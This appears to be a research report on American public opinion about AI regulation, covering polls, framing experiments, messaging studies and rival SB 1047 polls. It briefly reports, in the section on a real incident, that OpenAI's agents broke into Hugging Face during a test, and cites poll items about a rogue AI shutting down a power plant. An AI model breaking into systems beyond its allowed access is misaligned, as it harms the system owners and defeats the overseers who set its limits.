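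Some Democrats have since called for diplomacy of this kind. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes a request from Cantwell and 16 other senators for a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using frontier models. An agreement that China kept would answer the worry that only American companies would slow down. But if legislators waited for a treaty before passing domestic rules, China could delay those rules by refusing to sign.

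### Whether the China argument lowers support

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of the 2,000 people surveyed that spring rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 percent rated it 10. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 percent of adults said that leading the world in AI development was not too important or not at all important.

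People can want both leadership and safety rules, so pollsters have also asked voters to weigh the two. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), for the polling firm Change Research, did this, as did a poll by Napolitan News Service (2026). *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a poll of Republican voters for the advocacy group ARI, asked about a government power without mentioning any drawback.

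| Poll | Sample | Cost or risk set against regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | American companies become less competitive globally | Majority for stricter rules |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Strict rules might let a country like China lead | 43 percent saw limited regulation as the bigger risk, and 33 percent strict regulation |
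| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | The United States might cede its lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| ARI, May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | None | 81 percent would let the government delay a model that experts judged a serious threat |

In the April 2026 Change Research survey, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though they were more opposed than Democrats or independents. Swartz concludes that most voters choose safety when they have to choose. The public summary makes the direction of the result clear but gives neither the exact wording of the question nor any percentages for it, overall or by party. Change Research offers the full results through a data portal, but the summary alone doesn't show whether the majority was narrow or large, or whether the question described the two options fairly.

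The summary does contain one hint that China matters to Republicans. In March 2025, when the stated downside of stricter rules was that companies would be less competitive, majorities in every party supported the rules. For April 2026, when the stated downside was ceding the lead to China, Swartz says only that more Republicans supported them than opposed them. The mention of China may have reduced Republican support, but so may other changes in the wording or a year of Republican leaders opposing regulation.

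The Napolitan poll suggests that the form of the question also matters. Voters judged whether limited or strict regulation was the bigger risk, not which policy they preferred. More chose limited regulation than strict regulation, but not a majority, and about a quarter chose neither.

None of these polls measures how much the China argument changes people's minds. If a majority supports regulation after hearing about China, the argument may have moved nobody, or it may have cut support from 75 percent to 55. Measuring the effect would take a survey experiment in which only half the participants hear about China.

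The closest experiment is an older one, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a 2018 survey of American adults. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- a security official's argument that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead
- a warning from Elon Musk that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
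- the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Respondents then rated two policies, more investment in military AI and cooperation with China, which could include common safety standards. The article urging the country to stay ahead had little effect on support for either. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but the similar warning with Hawking's words had little effect. Testing three messages on two outcomes makes six comparisons, so there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one will look significant even if no message works. The effect of Musk's warning therefore needs confirmation. GovAI (2019) called its survey's findings "more suggestive than conclusive."

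The experiment is also a limited test of the China argument because the comparison group had read about the arms race too, so the results can't show how people react when they first hear of a race. The survey also included no question about binding rules on AI companies. Many respondents saw no conflict between competing and cooperating, and answers on the two policies were almost uncorrelated. Telling such people that there is a race may not turn them against safety rules unless a politician also persuades them that the rules would make their country lose.

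*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating AI. This gives opponents of binding rules some reason to expect that talking about AI's benefits will help them, but it isn't evidence about the effect of arguments that invoke China.

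### When people hear both sides

In most survey experiments on framing, each person reads a message from only one side. In politics people often hear both, which researchers call competitive framing. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested it in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), using a proposal to limit urban growth. An argument about preserving open space raised support, and an argument about economic costs lowered it. Among people who read both, support was close to that of people who read neither. But a strong argument outweighed a weak one even when people read the weak one more than once, and a weak argument sometimes pushed people toward the other side.

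An earlier study by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault suggests why framing effects often shrink when people hear both sides. People who hear only one side may judge the issue by whatever consideration the speaker has brought to mind, while those who hear both are more likely to rely on their own values.

Suppose 60 percent of voters support a testing rule, but support rises to 68 percent among people who hear only a message about escaped AI agents and falls to 53 percent among people who hear only a message about China. A group on either side could commission an honest poll with its own message in the question and announce a figure that suited it. After a campaign in which most voters heard both messages, support might return to about 60 percent.

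The ARI poll asked Republican voters to assume that national security experts had found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, and gave no reason to oppose a delay. The 81 percent who approved may well have meant it, but an opponent would dispute the experts' judgment or talk about China, and the poll didn't measure how many people would then change their minds. In the same poll, 77 percent supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China. In a Fox News (2026) poll that month, about six in ten Republicans preferred the United States to act independently on AI regulation rather than coordinate with other countries. Only the Fox question offered an alternative, though the two questions also differ in other ways, including ARI's use of Trump's name.

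A question that presents both sides usually better predicts how support will hold up in a debate, but the Change Research question mentioned only one objection to stricter rules. Opponents in a real campaign would also talk about small companies and delayed medicines. Chong and Druckman found in later work that when people hear opposing messages weeks apart, the more recent one tends to have more influence.

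Respondents have also already heard some of the arguments. If the China argument is as common as Moore said, it may influence answers to a poll that never mentions China, and an experiment that repeats it may find little effect because the argument persuaded people long before the survey.

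## Which descriptions of AI's harms raise public support

Campaigners for binding rules disagree about which of AI's harms to emphasize. Some lead with human extinction because they consider it the gravest danger. Critics object that this distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions and deepfake pornography. Other critics think extinction warnings are a poor way to win support, whether or not the danger is real, because extinction seems too remote to most people. The evidence that these warnings distract people from current harms is weak. There is better evidence that they seldom move people to act, but it is of little use for judging whether they raise support for a law.

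The studies are hard to compare because they measure different outcomes. Some measure how worried people are about a harm, some which message people find most persuasive, some whether people would act, and a few whether people support a rule. A message that does well on one measure may not do well on the others. For example, someone who reads about extinction may become more worried but still see no reason to support an audit requirement.

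### Whether extinction warnings distract people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second group read about its immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

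The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 points in June. On a ten-point scale, the June estimate was 0.31, but no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for three or four to look significant by chance.

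The experiments did not clearly show that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. In February, people who read the warnings rated AI slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points out of five. The best evidence of distraction came in May, when the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, but that result just missed significance after the correction. In the June experiment, run partly to retest earlier findings, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

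The study was probably large enough to detect an effect that mattered. The published figures for June imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the extinction headlines could have reduced concern about immediate harms by at most about 0.2 points out of ten, and few campaigners would change their message over an effect that small.

The experiments tested only whether extinction warnings distract individual readers from other harms. A reader can worry about two harms at once, but a Senate committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI cannot spend it on hiring software. Extinction warnings might therefore still reduce the attention other harms get in Congress or the news.

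Participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harms than immediate ones and that existential harms were less likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi summarizes the findings by saying that respondents were "much more worried about present risks." Judging by the ratings, they seem mainly to have doubted that a catastrophe would happen. Campaigners who want people to take extinction seriously may therefore be more persuasive if they give reasons to believe it is possible than if they describe how terrible it would be.

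None of these results measures support for a law. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in May they asked about AI policies. However, the published article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times.

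Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children came second, and their scores varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third. Respondents more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk did worst.

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written sentence can change a theme's position. This happened with mental health, where a line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the average sharply. Without that line, people picked the mental health messages as best about as often as worst. The low score for existential risk also rests on three sentences, and better-written ones might have scored higher.

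The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics," but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-assisted biological attack would also be a catastrophic risk under most definitions, so voters may be resisting the idea of AI wiping out humanity rather than messages about catastrophes in general.

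#### The psychological explanation

Trippenbach and colleagues give several psychological reasons why extinction makes a poor message. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. Someone who hears that AI will kill everyone may therefore dismiss the warning in order to stop thinking about it.

People also underestimate growth that compounds. A quantity that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, but someone who expects the first year's increase to repeat would predict only a sixfold rise. A warning that AI could soon improve itself at an accelerating rate may sound far-fetched for the same reason.

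The last obstacle Trippenbach and colleagues describe is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Similarly, under the availability heuristic, people judge an event more likely when examples come readily to mind. The researchers illustrate this with Google searches for "AI regulation," which stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings and rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a California teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. However, search data mostly track news coverage, and the researchers acknowledge that they are a poor guide to lasting interest.

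The paper also acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates in messages about AI. A simpler explanation, which fits the ratings Hoes and Gilardi collected, is that most people think extinction is unlikely. If so, they may have considered the message and rejected it because they found the evidence weak. That would matter to campaigners, because better evidence might persuade people who doubt the danger but would do little to persuade people who cannot bear to think about it.

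Nuclear war is hard to explain with the psychological account. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, drew an enormous audience, and the paper lists it among films that mobilized the public. The paper argues that the threat did not feel abstract to viewers because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it gives up much of the argument about fear of death. Nuclear war reminds people of death at least as strongly as AI does, so on this view the difference is that people had seen an example.

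#### Who ran the test, and what it measured

Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI's risks. Their coauthors are at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to demand rules, and they plainly take extinction seriously. They therefore had no obvious reason to want to find that warning of extinction persuades few people, though an organization that designs campaigns benefits from showing that campaigns need redesigning.

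The larger problem is that the method ranks messages against each other without a comparison group that saw no message, so it cannot show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. If a message about jobs would persuade 12 out of 100 people to sign a petition, one about children 10, and one about extinction 8, the extinction message would rank last even though it persuaded 8 people. People may also be wrong about what would persuade them.

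People can find a message compelling without supporting a safety law. Someone who worries about losing a job to AI may want retraining or higher unemployment benefits instead. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom thought of the risk as a political matter. They often felt that it was up to them to retrain.

The paper argues that pressure over one harm can produce rules that help with others. For instance, anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing, independent audits and liability, and regulators could then use the same powers against catastrophic risks. The paper acknowledges that this anger could also lead only to age limits on chatbots. A legislator who follows the paper's advice would have to write the wider duties into the bill from the start and explain to voters why a law about children also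 covers biological weapons.

#### A test of willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults and published it in March 2026. Participants read about different AI harms, and the group combined measures of their willingness to act into an index. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

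This trial is better evidence about action than a ranking of messages, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to read about different harms and gave them an action to take. It supports the claim that extinction is a weak message for mobilizing people. But the index only compares the harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that the extinction text persuaded 14 percent of readers. The petition figure covers everyone in the trial and doesn't show which text produced the signatures. Angry participants were more likely to act, but the researchers did not assign anger at random, and people already inclined to act may have been angrier.

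Like the Seismic Foundation, the group wanted findings that campaigners could use. In its funding appeal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised "actionable evidence" for AI safety advocates and consulting for at least two advocacy organizations. The harms it planned to cover included warfare and surveillance as well as jobs and extinction.

Relative to the leading theme, jobs did much better in the American test than in the British one. This may reflect differences between the two countries' economies, but the American test also did not include an environmental message, so jobs competed with one fewer strong theme.

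### What a real incident added

By the summer of 2026, campaigners could point to an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. It was the kind of example that nuclear films could draw on, though much smaller. The research firm Engagious, which was running dial tests at the time, rewrote its script to include the story.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with current problems, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then warned of catastrophe and ended with six government measures. In July, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly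 convincing, but conservatives did not.

The August version of the message used the story of the Hugging Face break-in instead of the executives' warnings. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, this version had a "sizable persuasive effect," and participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

This fits the idea that people reject extinction warnings for lack of an example. It fits less well with the idea that reminders of death make people defensive, since a more believable threat should then have made them more defensive. Legislators might conclude that describing something an AI system did will persuade conservatives better than a prediction by the person who sells it. That would also help explain why so many legislators cite the break-in.

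However, the tests are weak evidence for any of this. Engagious does not say who commissioned them, how many people took part or what scores the messages received. Dial groups are normally small, and the firm did not assign participants at random to the July or the August script. It also replaced an argument that AI was making people "dumber" with one that AI was dehumanizing, which scored much better, and added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Participants in August had also been exposed to two or three more weeks of AI news. Any of these differences could have made the audience more receptive. A fairer test would give half the participants the executives' warnings and half the break-in, on the same day and with the rest of the script unchanged.

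Participants in the July sessions supported the six measures, including testing by the Department of Energy, incident reporting, a kill switch and stronger export controls on chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds in larger samples, legislators need not convince people that AI might end civilization before asking them to support a testing law. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

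Engagious also tested a script against regulation, but it relied on large promises about health, food and longevity that participants did not believe. Some conservative men raised a stronger objection on their own, that nothing would make China restrain its own developers. The sessions therefore tested the safety message only against a weak script.

### Whether worry becomes support for a rule

The clearest experimental evidence that describing a harm can raise support for regulation comes from research on elections. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports experiments in which some Americans read about deceptive uses of AI by campaigns and others did not. Those who read about deception more strongly supported strict oversight of AI in elections and putting safety ahead of innovation in regulation. They were also more likely to support a complete stop to AI development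 and use.

Surprisingly, information about dishonest campaigning made more people want to end AI research altogether. Even without that information, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported a ban. Some people who supported a ban were probably expressing a general dislike of AI and might not support a particular bill. Still, the result shows that a message about a narrow, present-day harm can affect opinion on much broader rules, as Trippenbach and colleagues hope.

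An experiment by Brodeur and colleagues shows the size of such effects more clearly. Its 2,142 participants read good news, bad news or nothing about AI's effect on the environment, and were asked whether they supported stricter environmental regulation of AI companies. On a scale from −100 to 100, support averaged about 42 among those who read nothing. Bad news raised it by 5.4 points and good news lowered it by 4.2, which equals a rise of under 3 points and a fall of about 2 on a scale from 0 to 100.

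The fall after good news may be due to chance. It was not statistically significant when Brodeur and colleagues combined the messages from scientists and journalists, although good news from journalists alone had a significant effect. The rise after bad news was significant only on a more lenient one-sided test, which they used because they had predicted the direction of the effect. The messages also differed in subject, as the good news was mostly about energy efficiency in buildings and the bad news covered AI in general.

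The same messages each changed beliefs about five times as much as they changed support for regulation. Good news made people about 21 points more likely to think that AI would help the environment, and bad news made them 29 points less likely. A politician can therefore convince people that AI does harm but gain little support for a rule.

Short warnings about AI as a whole seem to have modest effects too. Bingaman, Brewer, Paintsil and Wilson (2021), in *"Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI"*, gave people a single sentence about AI's promise or its dangers, including "the end of humanity." Support for developing AI was 58 percent among people who read neither sentence, 59 percent among those who read about the promise and 55 percent among those who read about the dangers. Longer texts may have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment, some of 3,165 Americans read a mock news article of about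 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks, and the framing strongly influenced their beliefs about AI and their support for developing it. People can support developing AI and also want rules for it, so neither experiment's result on development shows how many would back a law.

#### Harms that voters would punish

When pollsters ask about penalties for a particular harm, the advantage of children over catastrophe largely disappears. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against preemption. They asked whether AI companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations:

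| What the AI system did | Voters who favored major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Voters wanted to punish a rogue AI system's shutdown of a power plant as much as a suicide linked to AI. The shutdown is far less severe than extinction, but it still involves a loss of control. The question told voters that the harm had happened, so they did not have to decide whether it was likely. This is another sign that messages about catastrophe struggle mainly because people doubt it will happen. However, the figures show only which penalties people favored, not whether a speech about power plants would win anyone over.

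The same survey asked voters whether they agreed with quotations from five public figures, without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment." Forty-four percent agreed with Senator Hawley that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth." Thirty-eight percent agreed with Sam Altman's hopes for faster scientific progress, and 35 percent agreed with David Sacks's call to cut red tape so that American companies win. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation had the least support, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing.

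Toscano and Stone conclude that calls for careful stewardship are more popular than praise of AI. They may be right, but the quotations differ in too many ways to show why. In his statement, the pope asks for justice and reverence for life, which few people would oppose, and does not mention a law. Hawley attacks a "rich and powerful elite" as much as a technology. The study had no control group, and people who agreed with a quotation may have already held that view.

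The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent heard about a congressional candidate with a randomly chosen party and one randomly chosen position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters were more likely to favor candidates who supported making AI companies liable for harms to children. This is good evidence that the position is popular, but the experiment compared positions rather than arguments, so a candidate could not learn from it whether to defend liability by talking about suicide or about jobs. Toscano and Stone advise taking people's statements about how they would vote "with a grain of salt."

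### Why different messages win

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears when they are sorted by outcome.

| Outcome | Study | Random assignment to messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Extinction headlines raised concern about existential risk |
| Persuasion | Trippenbach and colleagues | No, everyone compared many messages | Jobs first, existential risk last |
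| Persuasion | Engagious | No | A real incident did better with conservatives than executives' warnings |
| Willingness to act | Social Change Lab | Yes | Environmental harms first, extinction last |
| Support for a rule | *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* | Yes | News of election deception raised support |
| Support for a rule | Brodeur and colleagues | Yes | Bad environmental news raised support slightly |

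Extinction warnings can raise concern and still rank last when messages are compared, because those comparisons don't measure concern. The evidence supports critics who say that extinction is a poor opening for a campaign that needs people to sign petitions and call their representatives. It does not show that mentioning extinction reduces support for a bill, because the two randomized studies of support for a rule did not test extinction warnings.

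Which outcome matters depends on the speaker's goal. Suppose 70 percent of a district already supports mandatory testing and 1 percent would call their representative about it. Raising support to 73 percent would change little because the bill is already popular, but raising the share of callers to 2 percent would double the number of calls, even if the message persuaded no one new. An organizer would reasonably choose the message that produces more calls, perhaps one about children or a local data center. A legislator defending a bill against the charge that it addresses an imaginary danger may do better with an account of a real break-in.

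All of these studies except the dial tests took place before the incidents of summer 2026 became public. If people dismissed loss of control mainly because it had never happened, the same extinction messages might win more support now, but nobody has repeated the larger experiments to test this.

### The untested argument about speed and oversight

Legislators' favorite argument is that companies deploy AI faster than anyone can oversee it. The studies above don't test it, because they vary the harm described rather than whether anyone is in a position to prevent that harm. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to hear this argument and then measured their support for a binding rule, so claims that it wins or loses votes rest on polls and politicians' instincts.

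The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested the closest message in three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. It published the methods in May 2026. Participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or saw no message, then rated a set of policies, including independent audits of training data and, in the later waves, a right to sue companies whose AI products cause harm.

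FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) includes a message called "Critique of Status Quo," which says that "there are very few regulations on how AI can be developed and used" and that nobody holds developers accountable. This is close to the argument about weak oversight, although the message does not mention speed. It also says that companies put profit above the public interest and that Black, Brown and low-income communities suffer most, so readers who changed their minds could have been responding to any of these points.

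Another pair of messages allows a cleaner comparison because they use almost the same words, except that one says society is failing in its responsibility to make AI safe and the other says the government is. Comparing the two groups would show whether blaming the government rather than society makes a difference, but not whether mentioning the lack of oversight does, because both messages mention it. The experiments are also dated, since FrameWorks Institute began them before the release of ChatGPT and most of the messages concern biased data rather than frontier models.

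Surveys without experiments give some reason to expect the argument to work. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a nationally representative German survey from 2023 using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how answers to different questions depend on one another. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought existing policy was adequate, and on their politics. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that, in American data from 2023, people who trusted AI companies less tended to support regulation more.

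These patterns fit the argument that oversight is weak and companies cannot check themselves, but they do not show that politicians can raise support by making that argument. People who dislike regulation in general may tell pollsters that current policy is adequate because they don't want more of it. Similarly, people who distrust all large companies may want stricter rules for AI, banks and airlines alike, whether or not they have heard a politician argue for them.

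An experiment could settle much of this by randomly dividing people into four groups. One would read that AI is advancing quickly, another that no public body routinely inspects the most capable models, a third both claims, and the fourth a neutral passage of the same length. Everyone would then say whether they supported the same testing law, described in the same words. Reliably detecting a rise in support from 60 to 64 percent would require about 2,300 people per group, or 9,200 in all, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

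The claim about oversight might well be more persuasive than the claim about speed. About two-thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so a speech about speed mostly tells them what they believe. Fewer people probably know how little the government can see of a new model before its release, so the claim about oversight would tell more people something new.

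## How question wording, policy choices and party leaders change support

Polls usually find that most Americans want binding rules on AI, but the size of the majority depends heavily on which policy the question describes and which alternatives it offers. A pollster who offers only two extremes can find a majority for a policy that few people would pick first. Party leaders may also influence the answers, though there is much less evidence for that.

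### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from June 10 and 11, 2026. Daniel Colson founded the institute to campaign for oversight of AI. When it announced an earlier survey in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the institute argued that politicians "must act aggressively to regulate AI's next phases of development." It plainly hoped to find a majority for regulation, but it published every question, so readers can check how it found that majority.

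The best-known poll result is that mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes no regulation as an approach in which "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models." Under mandatory standards, companies would be "mandated to implement safety measures and security standards," with guardrails against extreme risks such as bioweapons and AI "evading human control." The institute says its central questions include the counterargument to regulation, but this one mentions no drawback to the guardrails.

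The institute counts this as one of eight ways it asked about federal oversight:

| Choice or proposal | For oversight | Against | Included an argument against oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | No |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Yes |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% | Yes |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% | Yes |
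| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | No |
| A formal review before release | 65% | 19% | Yes |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | Yes |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Yes |

Oversight won every time, consistent with the institute's conclusion that support persists "across question framings." But the 19-point spread can't be attributed to framing alone, because the questions also described different policies, such as a law that makes companies run tests and a program in which government experts run them. Support for the two most similar policies, both formal reviews, differed by only 3 points, even though one question was a forced choice and the other asked about a single proposal.

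The institute says it used split samples, in which random parts of the sample saw different versions of a question. But the published results don't show separate groups for any of the eight questions, so readers can't test the effect of framing by comparing randomly assigned wordings of the same policy. The sample also came from online panels that people choose to join, so the stated 4.2-point margin of error doesn't account for differences between people who join such panels and people who don't.

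Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch," the same figure that Lieu's office cited for its shutdown bill. This was an agree-or-disagree question that mentioned no drawbacks, and some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads. The result shows that few voters object to the idea of an off switch, but a question about who may use it might get a different response.

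### Why the alternative matters

The survey's most useful results come from questions that changed only the alternative to a ban on new data centers in people's communities. When the alternative was new data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose the data centers. When the alternative was data centers with guardrails, including safety requirements and help for displaced workers, support for the ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose the data centers.

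This could have happened without anyone changing their mind. A voter might like regulated data centers best, no data centers second and unregulated ones least. That voter would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. Because the options changed, this is not a framing effect.

The pattern was even stronger for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI. Sixty-three percent chose it over no regulation, but only 21 percent chose it over mandatory standards. Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill could honestly cite the 63 percent, and opponents could honestly cite the 21 percent. The institute interprets the 63 percent mainly as a rejection of leaving AI unregulated, which seems right.

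Polls on pausing AI have the same difficulty. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48 percent of Americans in a September Politico poll said that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause its development, while 31 percent wanted development to continue. Also in September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some of the people who chose a pause in the Politico poll might well have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

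Reported support also depends on which answers a pollster combines. In the institute's survey, 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI, 20 percent would let them set their own rules, and 50 percent would let them regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation." The institute adds the last two groups and reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But voters who want states to act only until Congress does may be happy for a federal law to override state laws. Adding them to the 16 percent instead gives up to 66 percent who could accept preemption if a federal law came with it.

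### Rival polls on one California bill

In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 each commissioned a poll on the bill and got nearly opposite results. The bill, which the governor vetoed that September, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. *California Likely Voter Survey* (David Binder Research, 2024) found 77 percent support. Three months later, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found 28 percent. According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the first poll, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned the second.

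The AI Policy Institute ran several polls of its own, including the one in *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024). In September it wrote another with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI.

| Poll | Sponsor or author | What people heard about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Supporters of the bill | Companies must "test for safety risks" and add "reasonable safeguards" against harms such as biological weapons | 77% | Not given |
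| AI Policy Institute, July | The institute | Supporters warn of cyberattacks; opponents say the bill will "needlessly create red tape" | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Chamber of Commerce | "Small startup companies" could pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not obeying "state bureaucrats" | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute and Ball, September | Both sides | Opponents fear centralized power and harm to open-source AI; supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons | 62% | 25% |

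The supporters' question mentioned no objections, and the Chamber's gave no reason to support the bill. Just before asking about the bill, the Chamber's pollster told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the Chamber's question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen," The American Prospect reported. A Chamber representative replied that the wording came from the bill.

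The Chamber's question was misleading as well as one-sided. The bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, so few small startups had anything to fear from it. Voters who opposed the bill in the Chamber's poll were therefore responding to a description quite different from the actual bill. The 49-point gap between the rival polls reflects misinformation as well as framing, so it greatly overstates how much a fair change of emphasis can shift support.

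The joint poll is the best guide to opinion among voters who have heard both sides. Its result of 62 percent falls within the 59 to 70 percent range the institute had found on its own that summer, so Ball's involvement did not noticeably lower it. The institute still ran the survey, but a skeptic had agreed to the questions in advance.

The rival pollsters also got different answers on whether California should act at all. Rosenblatt found that voters thought AI policy was best addressed federally, by 51 percent to 25. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34 percent wanted only the federal government to regulate. Both results may be accurate, since people can prefer a federal law and still want a state law if Congress doesn't pass one.

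### When people judge the arguments first

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people much more information than a poll question, which has room for only a sentence or two from each side. It briefs them on a proposal, asks them to rate arguments for and against it, and then asks whether they support it. Experts from each side review the material beforehand, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

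In July and August 2025 the program put several proposals to 1,202 adults. One would require AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government or an independent body would run the tests. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the share who found each argument very or somewhat convincing:

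| Argument | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For testing** | | | |
| AI is advancing quickly, and companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| AI errors have already done serious harm | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | 83% | 86% |
| Companies have used AI to harm customers for profit | 82% | 85% | 83% |
| AI programs can be biased | 77% | 77% | 79% |
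| **Against testing** | | | |
| Officials could insert their own bias into the tests | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Industry can set standards faster and has promised to test | 64% | 69% | 60% |
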